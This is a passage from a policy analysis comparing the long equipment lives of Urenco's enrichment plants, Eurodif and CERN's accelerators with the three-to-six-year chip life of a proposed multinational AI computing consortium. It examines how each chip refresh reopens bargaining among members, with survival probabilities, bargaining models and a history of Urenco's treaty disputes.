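313.1 ÷ 8,306.5 = 3.8 per cent a year

At that rate, it would take about 27 years to write off the full cost. This probably overstates the lives Urenco assigns to its machines, because a fully written-off machine no longer adds to the annual charge, but its purchase price stays in the total for as long as it is in use. Urenco has already written off €6,222.6 million, or three-quarters of the cost. If fully written-off machines accounted for a third of the total, the average for the rest would be about 18 years. However, any such machines have already outlasted their assigned lives.

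The total also includes €899.4 million for eventually dismantling the plants. This cost is not for machinery and has a separate schedule of up to 55 years.

Spending on new equipment gives a second check. Urenco added about €400 million of plant and machinery in 2025 and €240 million in 2024, equal to 4.7 and 3.0 per cent of the cost of its plant and machinery at the start of each year. Some of that was for expansion, so the company was probably replacing less than 4 per cent of its machinery a year. Two years is a short sample for equipment that lasts this long, and the refurbishment programme may raise the figure. Even so, both methods give an annual rate of a few per cent.

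### How Eurodif's plant became obsolete

Eurodif's diffusion plant at Tricastin ran for 33 years, from 1979 until 7 June 2012, and once met about a quarter of world demand for enrichment. AREVA, the French nuclear company that operated the plant, began winding it down in mid-2011 as a centrifuge plant took over, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The new plant, Georges Besse II, cost more than €3 billion and uses a fiftieth as much electricity, according to AREVA's *EURODIF’s uranium enrichment plant ceases production permanently* (2012).

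The old plant ran without interruption until it was shut down. Its economic life ended because a replacement could do the same work much more cheaply, as also happens with AI chips. Gaseous diffusion takes roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Assuming electricity costs €40 a megawatt-hour, that is €96 per SWU, compared with about €2 for a centrifuge. At the new plant's planned output of 7.5 million SWU a year, the saving would be about €700 million annually, enough to repay €3 billion in a little over four years. This calculation ignores all other running costs, but the payback period is within the range for replacing H100s with B200s in a hall that has no spare power. Eurodif's owners faced this choice once in 33 years, while chip owners may face it with each new generation.

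They could perhaps have faced it much earlier. AREVA described diffusion as the most efficient enrichment technology available when the plant was built. That is generous, because Urenco formally opened its first commercial centrifuge plant at Almelo in 1977, two years before Eurodif started production. Diffusion was still the only method that Western countries had proved at that scale, though, and France had no access to Urenco's centrifuges until 2006, when AREVA took half of Enrichment Technology Company, which makes them.

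Eurodif's plant therefore ran for 33 years partly because France had to wait so long for better machines. A consortium that could not buy new AI chips might also keep its old ones for a long time, but that would not show that they were still competitive.

### CERN's accelerators

The histories of four large CERN machines are relevant to the comparison. The dates below come from CERN, and the LHC's planned end date is from CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024).

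| Machine | First beam | End of operation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton Synchrotron (PS) | 1959 | Still in service | Supplies particles to larger machines |
| Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS) | 1976 | Still in service | Supplies particles to the LHC |
| Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) | 1989 | 2000 | CERN reused its tunnel for the LHC |
| Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | 2008 | 2041 (planned) | Restarts in 2030 after an upgrade |

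All the machines still in service are currently off for maintenance and upgrades. The smaller ones will return in stages from 2028.

The Proton Synchrotron (PS) is one of the two oldest working accelerators in the world, according to CERN Courier's *CERN's proton synchrotron turns 60* (2020), yet it was the most powerful only briefly after it started. By the measure applied to AI clusters, its competitive life was very short. CERN kept it useful by using it, from the 1970s, mainly as an injector, which brings particles up to the speed that a larger accelerator needs. Protons on their way to the LHC pass through the PS and then the SPS.

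CERN also kept improving the PS. Engineers added a booster ring in 1972 and made many later changes, which together increased the intensity of the proton beam a thousandfold, according to CERN's *The Proton Synchrotron*. The PS's age of 67 years therefore refers to its ring and basic design.

Old AI chips can do valuable work, answering users' questions or producing training data, while a newer cluster trains the next model. But the newer cluster would run without them. The LHC, by contrast, depends on its injectors, and if CERN had scrapped one of them, the Proton Synchrotron (PS), it would have had to build a replacement.

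LEP lasted a much shorter time, 11 years. It collided electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. After seven years, CERN began adding superconducting cavities, eventually as many as 288, to accelerate the particles to twice the energy. LEP reached its highest energy in 2000 and was still in working order that November, when CERN shut it down and scrapped it to clear the tunnel for the LHC. By 2041, the tunnel will have served for 52 years.

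The first beams did not circulate in the LHC until September 2008. CERN could leave the tunnel without a working collider for almost eight years because LEP's data kept their value and no competitor was about to make the LHC pointless. An AI consortium aiming for the frontier could not wait nearly that long between its first cluster and its second.

CERN switched off the LHC in late June 2026 for its largest upgrade and will restart it as the High-Luminosity LHC in June 2030. "Luminosity" measures how many collisions the machine can produce, and the upgrade should raise it to as much as ten times the original design. CERN currently plans to run the machine until 2041, 33 years after the first beam, counting the shutdowns. The restart has already slipped by about a year (Lamont, *Updated schedule for CERN's accelerators*), so the end date may move as well.

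CERN is replacing 1.2 kilometres of the ring, less than 5 per cent of it, along with four magnets elsewhere, according to CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026). One reason is radiation damage to the "triplets", groups of magnets that squeeze the beams just before they collide. Zerlauth (2025), a CERN physicist, told a conference that the project's budget is about $1.5 billion. Spread over the 11 years of operation that should follow, this is under $140 million a year. Replacing the chips and network in Juijn and colleagues' cluster every four years would cost more than thirty times as much. Even if new detectors doubled the cost of CERN's upgrade, replacing the cluster's equipment would still cost more than fifteen times as much.

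Equipment close to the collisions, or full of electronics, has a shorter life. CMS, one of the LHC's two largest detectors, has a silicon tracker that records the paths of particles. The main part of the tracker lasted 19 years, from its installation in 2007 to its removal in November 2026. The innermost part, the pixel detector, was replaced in 2017, and the replacement came out after less than ten years, although about 95 per cent of its channels still worked. The new collider will produce more particles than either part could handle.

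Engineers at ATLAS, the other large detector, have removed hundreds of servers used to select which collisions to record, freeing space and power for the upgrade. Another CERN experiment will reuse the machines. In each of these cases, CERN could replace electronics without replacing the collider, where most of the money had gone, whereas in an AI cluster the electronics are the main investment.

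### Why the older machines stayed useful

A kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 per cent is the same whether it comes from a 1982 centrifuge or a new one, just as a working A100 gives results as good as a B200's. Enrichment and computing differ in how customers' needs change over time. A reactor needs roughly as much enrichment thirty years after it opens as it did at the start, whereas the developer of a leading AI model needs much more computing power for each new model because its rivals are using more.

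Reactor owners also know their needs long in advance. Urenco had €21.3 billion of orders at the end of 2025, with deliveries running into the 2040s. Governments can still change this demand. In 2025 Belgium shut three reactors and Taiwan closed its last one, while South Korea gave a 40-year-old reactor permission to run for another ten years. But an enrichment company usually has years to adjust when a government decides to close a reactor. Even if it can't match the largest plant in the world, an old centrifuge plant remains useful as long as enough reactors buy its output at a price that covers its costs.

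Some discoveries do require a collider near the frontier, but the frontier has moved slowly. The United States began a larger machine in Texas and cancelled it in 1993, which left the LHC without a direct rival. In June 2026, nearly 18 years after the LHC's first beam, CERN still described it as the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. The one-year delay to the LHC's successor inconvenienced physicists but did not put CERN behind anyone. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, an AI cluster that opened a year late would already have lost 60 per cent of its relative power.

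Physicists also combine data from many years. The upgraded LHC is meant to collect 3,000 inverse femtobarns (a measure of accumulated collisions) at more than 250 a year, which would take up to 12 years. Each year's collisions would add to the total even if the collider never got faster. By contrast, running old AI chips for another year would not help their owner catch up with a rival that has a bigger cluster.

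The slow pace therefore depended partly on circumstances. The PS quickly lost its lead once it had a competitor, and Eurodif's plant became obsolete once France could buy centrifuges. If physics laboratories had raced to build colliders as AI companies now race to build clusters, CERN might have had to replace the LHC much sooner, even if its magnets still worked well.

The comparison below estimates the share of its original investment that each facility uses up in a year, assuming no growth. Urenco's figure comes from its accounts. For Eurodif and the two colliders, the figure is one divided by the facility's life in years, which leaves out repairs and upgrades. The AI cluster's figure spreads Juijn and colleagues' €18 billion of chips and network over three to six years and their €6.5 billion of buildings, cooling and power equipment over 25, which gives 13 to 26 per cent a year. Urenco's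 figure on the same basis, with buildings included, is 3.4 per cent, so the AI consortium would have to replace its capital roughly four to eight times as fast to stay the same size.

| Facility | Life of the site | Life of the main machines | Share of capital replaced a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco's centrifuge plants | 53 years so far at Almelo | Up to 34 years at Capenhurst; refurbishment begins after about 17 at Eunice | 3 to 4 per cent |
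| Eurodif's diffusion plant | 47 years so far at Tricastin, including the centrifuge plant that replaced it | 33 years | About 3 per cent |
| LEP | 52 years by 2041, in the tunnel it shared with the LHC | 11 years | About 9 per cent, excluding the tunnel |
| LHC | The same tunnel | 33 years, if it runs until 2041 | About 3 per cent, excluding the tunnel |
| Proposed European AI cluster | 20 to 25 years for cooling and power equipment | 3 to 6 years | 13 to 26 per cent |

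## What each refresh reopens, and who can block it

An AI consortium has to replace 13 to 26 per cent of its capital every year. At each refresh, the members have to find the money and decide whose chips to buy, where to put them and who may use them. A single member or outside party may be able to block any of these decisions.

### What the members have to settle

| Item | Question at each refresh | Who can block it |
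|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Replace the old cluster at the same size, or try to keep up with the leaders? | Members and their parliaments |
| Each member's share | Keep the founding formula, or change it to reflect wealth or use? | Any member that would pay more, and its parliament |
| Computing time | How much time does each member get on the new chips, and for what work? | Members, especially those that would lose time |
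| Supplier | Whose chips, at what price, and when will they arrive? | The chip maker and the state that licenses its exports |
| Site and power | Can the old halls take the new chips, or does the consortium need another site? | The host state, its planners and its grid operator |
| Security rules | Who may enter the site or copy a trained model? | Members, the host state and possibly the exporting state |
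| Old chips | Sell them, keep them running or share them out? | Members, and the exporting state if resale needs its permission |

A founding treaty can settle some of these items in advance. An AI consortium could adopt a payment formula like CERN's and keep it, and it could divide computing time by formula too. The budget and the supplier are harder to settle, because the treaty's drafters cannot know the price and performance of chips that do not yet exist. The members could promise to spend €10 billion every five years, but they would not know whether that would buy a leading cluster or a minor one.

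Members can also use a vote on one item to bargain over another. A member that has no objection to the chips can withhold its vote on the budget until it gets more computing time, or until one of its companies wins the contract for the new cooling system.

Governments negotiate the purchase, but parliaments usually have to approve the money. Parliamentary terms last four or five years in most democracies, so if the chips are replaced every five years, nearly every member country would have a new parliament at each refresh. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, model negotiations in which one government may lose office and its successor may not honour the agreement. Their examples include the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. A new government could abandon a refresh even more easily than a treaty, since it would only have to decline to pay.

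The host state can delay a refresh whatever the voting rule is. Replacing H100s one for one with B200s would raise the chips' power draw by more than 40 per cent, and the site could run the new chips only if the host's grid operator supplied the extra electricity. The host could also refuse entry to another member's engineers on security grounds.

### Suppliers and their governments

Even if the members vote for a refresh, a chip maker can block it by declining to sell, or a government by declining to license the export. The members would have few other suppliers to turn to. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the market for sensitive nuclear equipment. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

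Belfield would use this scarcity to make states follow safety rules. Under a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A consortium would then need outside approval for each refresh. This requirement might stop the consortium from training something dangerous on the new chips, but an exporting state with the same power to block a refresh could use it to demand concessions on trade or defence.

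Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to reduce its members' dependence on the United States, but it would still rely on American chips. They note that reducing that reliance would require a parallel investment in chip making. They put the cost of bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States at more than $500 billion over 20 years, many times what Juijn and colleagues wanted for the whole European cluster.

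A supplier can also cause trouble by quoting a higher price or a later delivery date. The installed chips would keep working, so the supplier would have the most power over the consortium when a refresh was due. Over 30 years, the consortium would need five refreshes with five-year chips and nine with three-year chips.

Urenco is in a much stronger position because it owns half of its centrifuge maker, Enrichment Technology Company. AREVA's successor, Orano, owns the other half. No outside manufacturer can cut Urenco off, although Orano and the governments that control the technology still have a say. Because centrifuges last so long, Urenco could also wait out a dispute that would leave an AI consortium far behind its rivals.

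### Five members over thirty years

The risks of repeated consent add up quickly. Suppose five states own equal shares of a cluster, each pays €2 billion towards €10 billion of chips, and they want to keep it running for 30 years. If the chips last five years, the members must buy new ones five times after the founding, in years 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. If the chips last three years, they must do so nine times.

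Assume that each member agrees to each renewal with probability p, whatever the others do, and that a single refusal ends the consortium. With n renewals, the chance of lasting 30 years is

p^(5n)

If p is 99 per cent, the chance of getting every consent is 0.99^25, or 78 per cent, with five-year chips and 0.99^45, or 64 per cent, with three-year chips. An enrichment plant whose owners replaced the machines once in that time would need only five consents, so its chance would be 95 per cent.

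If agreement from four of the five members is enough, each renewal succeeds with probability

p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all five agree, and the second is the chance that exactly one refuses. When p is 99 per cent, the total is 99.9 per cent, and nine renewals in a row succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

| Chance that each member agrees | All five must agree, five renewals | All five must agree, nine renewals | Four are enough, five renewals | Four are enough, nine renewals |
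|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 78 per cent | 64 per cent | More than 99 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 28 per cent | 10 per cent | 89 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 7 per cent | 1 per cent | 65 per cent | 47 per cent |

At 99 per cent, the voting rule matters more than chip lifetime. A consortium that requires unanimity loses 14 percentage points by moving from five-year to three-year chips, but gains 35 points by dropping the unanimity rule, even with three-year chips. If members are less reliable, a short chip lifetime does considerable damage under either rule. Nobody has measured p for a consortium of this kind, so the table is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how one would fare.

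### How far to trust the example

The members' decisions would often be linked, because a recession, a slump in AI or a scandal at the cluster could turn several governments against a purchase at once. In the extreme case, where all five always decide the same way, a 99 per cent chance of agreement at each renewal gives a 91 per cent chance of surviving nine renewals. If members decided independently, the chance would be 64 per cent under a unanimity rule and 99 per cent under the four-of-five rule. Linked decisions therefore make a unanimous consortium much more likely to survive, but they make a four-of-five consortium less likely to, because being able to outvote one member doesn't help when all five refuse.

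The risk could also all come from one member. If four members were certain to agree to each renewal and the fifth were 95 per cent likely to, the average would still be 99 per cent. Under unanimity, the consortium would have a 63 per cent chance of surviving nine renewals, almost the same as before, but under the four-of-five rule it would always survive. Majority voting therefore protects best against a single difficult member, as long as that member is not the host state.

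The four-of-five figure holds only if a member that refuses once pays the next time. If it leaves for good, and the other four must all agree from then on, the chance of surviving nine renewals falls from 99 to 94 per cent. Each of the four would also have to pay €2.5 billion instead of €2 billion, which would make another refusal more likely.

Each refresh would need more money than the last if the members wanted to remain at the frontier. A consortium that started with €10 billion of chips would need €69 billion after three years, or €248 billion after five, to match the 1.9-fold annual growth that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster. No group of mid-sized states is likely to pay €248 billion, so either that growth would have to slow or the members would have to stop trying to keep up. A shorter chip life means more votes, but the increase to approve at each one would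 be smaller than after a five-year gap.

The odds could also change with experience. Belfield hopes that partners will build trust as they go, but they may also find out that somebody else is getting most of the benefit. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that any party can leave at any time and that favour one party, though nobody knows at the start which one. Parties leave once they are convinced enough that they are not the favoured one, and the agreement can end too early or last too long. Vague terms make it last longer because the parties learn more slowly who is losing. Detailed logs of computing time would help members check on one another, but by the second refresh a member might also learn from them that it had mostly been paying for other countries' research.

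The example's most pessimistic assumption is probably that one refusal ends the institution. The old chips would still run, and the members could vote again a year later. If they had one more try at each renewal, with the same odds, the chance of surviving nine renewals under unanimity would rise from 64 to 98 per cent. But each year's delay would put the cluster further behind its rivals. The 64 per cent figure therefore probably understates the institution's chance of surviving and overstates its chance of staying at the frontier.

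### Why repeated bargaining might do harm

A member that refuses may simply want better terms. If each member in the example expects €2.4 billion of benefit for its €2 billion, each gains €0.4 billion from the purchase. When one threatens to block it, the other four stand to lose €1.6 billion in total, so they would be better off paying almost that much of the fifth member's bill than letting the purchase fail. The fifth member could cut its payment from €2 billion to little more than €0.4 billion. But all five can make the same threat, and if several do, the others' gains may not be enough to meet the demands.

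Economists call this hold-up. Oliver Hart and Oliver Williamson, who helped develop the theory of incomplete contracts, start from the fact that partners cannot foresee everything a long contract should cover. Once one partner has invested in something that is worth more inside the partnership than outside, another can exploit a gap in the contract to demand a larger share. In a cluster, the investments at risk include the building, the grid connection and the staff who know how to run it. The old chips add less, because they may have lost most of their value by the time of a refresh. Hold-up may therefore be less severe than in a partnership that has just paid for a new plant, but the members of an AI consortium would face it far more often.

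According to political scientist George Tsebelis's veto-player theory, the status quo is harder to change when more people or institutions have to agree and their preferences are further apart. That often helps a treaty survive, since it stays in force if nobody does anything. But if the members of an AI consortium can't agree to replace their ageing chips, the cluster will fall behind.

### Why it might help

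Long agreements have their own problem, because each state has more to gain from holding out for good terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two deals before they can cooperate. Each prefers a different deal, and both lose something for as long as they disagree. The first to give in accepts the other's choice. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

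T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here the first state gets x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, while the second state gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Without a deal, the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount the future at rate r. States that care more about the future have a smaller r and hold out longer. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, each state loses 5 a year and r is 10 per cent. The expected delay is one year, with a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that year.

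Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperating will last only a limited time. A rough extension of the model adds 1/N to the discount rate for a deal that states expect to last N years. With Fearon's numbers, a 30-year deal would then take nine months to reach, and a three-year deal less than three months. But covering 30 years would take ten three-year deals, including the founding one, and about 2.3 years of bargaining in total. Short agreements lower the risk of a long stalemate at the start but increase the total time members spend bargaining.

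Five percentage points of the computing time on one €10 billion set of chips are worth about €500 million. If the founding treaty fixed members' shares for all ten three-year sets, the same five points would be worth €5 billion, and a government would have good reason to fight much harder for them.

Fearon's evidence includes rounds of world trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the main concessions came just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let such deadlines pass while the Americans and Europeans each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. A delivery slot for new chips could serve as a deadline, but only if the members believed they would lose the slot by not agreeing in time.

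The theory is less secure than the formula suggests. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, notes that Fearon's result disappears in another standard model, in which the two sides take turns making offers. Fearon also accepts that states may settle at once if they know each other's interests and can divide the benefits any way they like. In a refresh, members can split the bill or the computing time almost any way they want, but they usually have to choose one main supplier and one site. Choosing a supplier or site is closer to Fearon's model and more likely to produce a long standoff.

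Having more than two members can help, because the others may go ahead without a state that holds out. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act, in which France and Germany raised the prospect of their own free trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. The four-of-five rule lets members of an AI consortium make the same threat. The threat would not work on a member that the others could not replace, such as the host state or one that made a vital part of the chips. Past rounds can also make bargaining easier, because members can work from the previous formula instead of starting from scratch.

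#### Renegotiation as insurance

Koremenos sees planned renegotiation as insurance. In one example, a joint research venture will earn two states $25 billion. Each invests the same amount and expects half the profit, but neither knows which country's industry will benefit more from the results. A permanent agreement may leave one state with a bad bargain, but if they agree to renegotiate after a few years, they can raise the contribution of the state that is gaining more. States that dislike risk may then join a venture they would otherwise refuse.

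The insurance is worth having only when the risk it removes outweighs the burden of renegotiating. In Koremenos's model, renegotiation becomes more valuable as uncertainty about the division of benefits grows, and less valuable when other events make those benefits hard to measure. A consortium can measure computing time precisely, so it could correct an unfair division of hours at the first refresh. Measuring how much the cluster had raised each member's economic output would be much harder, because many other things affect growth.

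The model also assumes that relative bargaining power stays the same. If the state that gains most also becomes more powerful, it can resist giving the gains back, and renegotiation protects the other state less. This limitation is serious for AI because the member that learns most from the first cluster may need its partners least when the group buys the second.

Evidence from treaties supports the general idea. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested it on a random sample of international agreements and found that states set time limits more often when uncertainty was greater and less often when doing so was burdensome. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, argue that states reopen investment treaties when they learn more about the legal and political consequences. Those treaties have no chips to replace,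 so the owners of a long-lived plant might still have to renegotiate. But they could wait until they had learned something that made it worthwhile, whereas ageing chips would force an AI consortium to negotiate on schedule.

In Koremenos's main case, the states renegotiate once, when they have learned how the agreement works, and then make it permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took this form. An AI consortium could review the formula for its members' shares at the first refresh and then make it permanent. It would still have to agree on a new budget at every refresh, because the cost of chips and the size of rival clusters would keep changing.

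#### Punishing a member that cheats

The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane explained how states can cooperate without a world government to enforce their promises. If states expect to deal with one another again, each can make its future cooperation depend on how the others behave now. Fearon gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could retaliate against an attack. By this reasoning, several small purchases are safer than one large one, because a member that cheats after the first purchase can lose its partners' support for the rest.

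The condition for such a threat to work, in Fearon's model, is

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where Δ is the time before the partners can detect cheating and respond, a is the cheater's annual gain until then, c is its annual loss afterwards, and z is what it would have earned each year by keeping its promise. The partners' response is to stop cooperating permanently. Take a state that earns €0.5 billion a year from honest membership, could gain €2 billion a year by cheating, and would lose €1 billion a year once cooperation ended. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threat works if the partners can respond within 6.9 years. If their only response is to refuse to pay for new equipment, it would work with three-year or five-year chips but not with centrifuges that need replacing after 17 years. If cheating were worth €4 billion a year, the limit would fall to 3.6 years, and only the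 three-year chips would meet it.

A recurring veto can therefore be a valuable safeguard. If partners found the host using the cluster for secret weapons work, they could refuse to buy it another set of chips, without having to retake the building. How much that would deter the host also depends on how valuable the existing chips are and when the next purchase is due, which a later section covers.

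Partners' threat to withhold money for new chips is much weaker when the host can gain a lot immediately from a single act. Belfield notes that the most capable AI systems take months to train. A host that wanted to train one dangerous model could finish well before the next refresh, and losing its partners' money would matter to it only if it still needed new chips afterwards.

### Rules for buying again

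Any rule that makes purchases more reliable also makes it harder for partners to stop them, so the founders have to decide which refusals they want to prevent. A multi-year budget would prevent many routine refusals. With seven-year budgets, the members would vote on funding four times in the 30 years after the founding. If those were the only votes and each had to be unanimous, the chance of survival would be 82 per cent, whether the chips lasted three years or five. But the members would have to guess chip prices years ahead, and a new parliament might still refuse to pay what the last one had promised. Partners who discovered misuse soon after a budget vote might also have to keep paying for years.

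The members could pay into a replacement fund every year so that the money would be ready. In the example, each would pay €400 million a year for five-year chips or about €670 million for three-year chips. A government short of money might demand its contributions back, especially if the purchase was still years away. The fund would also cover only the cost the founders had expected. If the price of a competitive cluster had doubled by the time of the purchase, the members would have half the money and would still have to negotiate over the rest.

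Majority voting stops one member from blocking a purchase, but it does not make that member pay. It can also make a state less willing to join, since the others could commit it to spending that its own parliament opposes. Abecassis and colleagues recommend quick decisions and considerable freedom for managers, under the members' supervision. If managers could choose the supplier and delivery date within an agreed budget, members would not need to vote on those choices. But managers could not safely settle questions that affect national security, such as which member may use a new model first.

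A consortium could instead reduce, or dilute, the share of a member that does not pay. Suppose one of the five skips the first refresh and the other four cover the €10 billion. If shares depend on everything members have ever paid, the absent member's share falls from 20 to 10 per cent. If they depend only on the chips still in use, it falls to zero once the old ones are gone. A short equipment life can thus make dilution a severe penalty. Rich members could also abuse it by proposing a bigger purchase than a poorer partner could afford, in order to push it out. Abecassis and colleagues would let members contribute equipment, data or staff as well as money, and scale their access accordingly. That would help a member with little cash, but the members would have to agree on what each contribution was worth.

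Buying some chips every year would avoid a single large confrontation. With five-year chips, the members would spend €2 billion a year instead of €10 billion every five years, and if one year's purchase failed, the cluster would lose about a fifth of its chips, not all of them. But the members would have to agree to 29 renewals in 30 years. If any refusal still ended the consortium, and each of the five members had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing each time, the consortium would have only a 23 per cent chance of surviving. To restore the 78 per cent chance it has with five-yearly purchases, each member's chance of refusing would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.17 per cent. Smaller payments might make refusals that rare, especially if they became a routine part of national budgets. The cluster would also end up with five generations or batches of chips, which would be difficult to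 use together for one training run because much of the network fits only one generation.

Leasing would spread the cost and leave the resale risk with the owner of the chips. The owner would charge for that risk, and the rent could rise sharply when the lease ended, as H100 rents did in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a partnership might begin with rented computing power but warn against depending on it. A foreign provider could interfere with the models, fail to protect the data or cut off access during a political dispute. Leasing chips for the consortium's own building would reduce some of these risks, but the supplier could still refuse to renew the lease.

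The founders also need to choose a default for what happens to the shared facility if the members fail to agree. In Fearon's model, the state that loses least without a deal usually has the stronger bargaining position. If the default leaves the old chips running in the host's building under the host's control, the host can hold out longer than its partners. If the default is to repeat the last purchase with the same shares, a member that wants different terms has to persuade the others before anything changes. But many parliaments would be reluctant to accept such an open-ended commitment, and it would not oblige the chip maker to sell.

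If purchases continued by default, the partners would lose their simplest response to misuse unless they kept a separate veto for it. The treaty could, for example, let any two members suspend a purchase if inspectors found that someone had used the cluster for forbidden work. The inspectors would need access to records that the host might control, and members whose real objection was to the bill would have a reason to allege misuse.

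## What happened when Urenco and CERN had to build again

Urenco's and CERN's members have reopened major terms at least ten times since 1968, even though their machines are long-lived. An obsolete plant caused only one of these renegotiations, and that plant belonged to France, which was not yet a partner in the centrifuge business. The other disputes and deals began when somebody wanted a new plant, machine or owner, a new use for the technology, or a smaller bill.

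### Urenco's rules

The Treaty of Almelo took effect on 19 July 1971. The official text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each of the three governments, or the companies it nominates, to an equal interest in the joint business. A Joint Committee supervises the business. Each government has one representative on the committee, with one vote, and every decision must be unanimous.

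The committee decides where major plants go, who may own the companies, and whether enriched uranium, equipment or secret designs may leave the three countries. Its decisions must be unanimous, so any one government can block a new site, a new shareholder or an export. Replacing worn-out centrifuges in an existing plant is not one of these decisions, so Urenco does not need a unanimous vote to stay the same size.

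The treaty also makes it hard for a reluctant partner to block expansion that serves customers in the three countries. Urenco must try to meet every order from those customers, even if that takes a new plant. If the company and the other governments will not pay the full cost, the country that wants the fuel can pay the rest, and Urenco must then fill the order. An AI consortium could adopt a similar rule, so that members who wanted more chips could buy them without making the others pay. But Urenco's rule does not cover orders from other countries, and one such order caused Urenco's worst quarrel.

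No member could leave the treaty for its first ten years. Since July 1981, any member can withdraw on one year's notice, but it would still have to protect the secrets and maintain safeguards. These are the inspections and accounting that show nobody is diverting uranium to weapons. The treaty has no expiry date, so members don't have to renew it. The Dutch government's treaty register records no withdrawal.

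### Brazil, Almelo and Gronau

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, an enrichment plant and a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It wanted centrifuges. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021), a history based on German archives, reports that the Dutch and British vetoed the export of Urenco's technology. West Germany therefore had to offer a less efficient method of its own.

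Brazil would also need fuel for its reactors. In March 1976 the Dutch agreed in the Joint Committee that Urenco could supply it, which would require a much larger plant at Almelo. The date comes from Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power, whose account of the dispute draws on a history thesis from Groningen. Also in 1976, the Dutch companies that held 45 per cent of the Netherlands' part of the business refused to invest any more. The Dutch state had to pay for the expansion itself, at the time when supplying Brazil was hardest to defend in parliament.

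The argument was mainly about plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be used in bombs. The Dutch wanted strict rules on how Brazil would store any it extracted, while Britain and West Germany thought the existing international safeguards were enough. The smallest party in the Dutch coalition threatened to bring down the government. The Labour Party, which led the coalition, faced a rebellion at a party congress, which voted 6,511 to 5,114 against expanding Almelo, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Partijcongressen tegen uitbreiding Urenco*, part of a Dutch chronology of nuclear power. Britain and West Germany threatened not to continue with the treaty after 1981, and West Germany said it would build a plant on its own territory if the Dutch did not decide soon.

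In December 1977 a new Dutch government gave way and agreed that Brazil could store plutonium under international rules if such rules existed by 1985, and that the parties would otherwise work something out. At the start of February 1978 parliament approved the larger plant but rejected this compromise, demanding a firm storage agreement before deliveries began in 1981. The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978) reported that Britain and West Germany could have claimed enormous damages if parliament had refused the expansion. It added that some West German businessmen were disappointed by the approval, because they wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build at Gronau, just across the border. This was an intelligence assessment rather than a record of the talks, but Urenco's German shareholder did apply for a licence to build at Gronau on 9 March, as an official notice from Land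 Nordrhein-Westfalen confirms.

Work on the site at Almelo began on 16 May, before the final decision, with a state advance of 2.5 million guilders. Parliament narrowly approved the supply to Brazil at the end of June. The parties in favour held 81 of the 150 seats, and the Christian Democrat rebels dropped their opposition under the threat of a cabinet crisis, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Druk om niet akkoord te gaan met uitbreiding UCN*.

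It took the Dutch two and a half years to reach an exchange of letters with Brazil and West Germany, in September 1978. The letters, published by the Dutch government (1978), show that the Dutch obtained written safeguards for the exported uranium and for any nuclear material later produced from it. In return, Brazil got its contract and West Germany got its site. The British energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament that by February 1979 the three Urenco governments had agreed to capacities of 600,000 SWU a year at Almelo and 400,000 at Capenhurst, and to an eventual plant at Gronau (Hansard, 1979).

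The Dutch may have expected a better bargain. Bannink writes that parliament supported the expansion at Almelo because it assumed this would prevent a plant in Germany. Secret agreements in the Joint Committee had already allowed a German plant, but only once Urenco's capacity reached 2 million SWU a year. At the start of 1980, capacity was still about 460,000 SWU a year, according to Hansard (1980). The Dutch had also gone through a political crisis over enriching uranium for Brazil, but Urenco moved that work from Almelo to Capenhurst in 1981, and Brazil's orders turned out to be much smaller than planned.

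The delay did little damage to Urenco's business. By 1977 the expected boom in nuclear power had faded, and the world needed only half the enrichment that existing plants could provide.

### Sharing centrifuges with America and France

Urenco needed another treaty before it could build in the United States, because centrifuge secrets would have to leave the three founding countries. The four governments signed the Treaty of Washington on 24 July 1992, and it took effect on 1 February 1995. The United States accepted the same conditions as those in the Treaty of Almelo.

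The treaty took only two and a half of the 23 years Urenco needed to get an American plant running, so governments were not the main cause of delay. Urenco commissioned a detailed cost study for the plant in 1987, according to the campaign group Public Citizen. Its first chosen site, in Louisiana, failed after residents accused the company of environmental racism, and a second attempt in Tennessee failed in 2002. The plant at Eunice, New Mexico, got a licence in 2006 and enriched its first uranium in 2010. An AI consortium that wanted a new site for its second cluster might also wait much longer for local residents to agree than for its own members.

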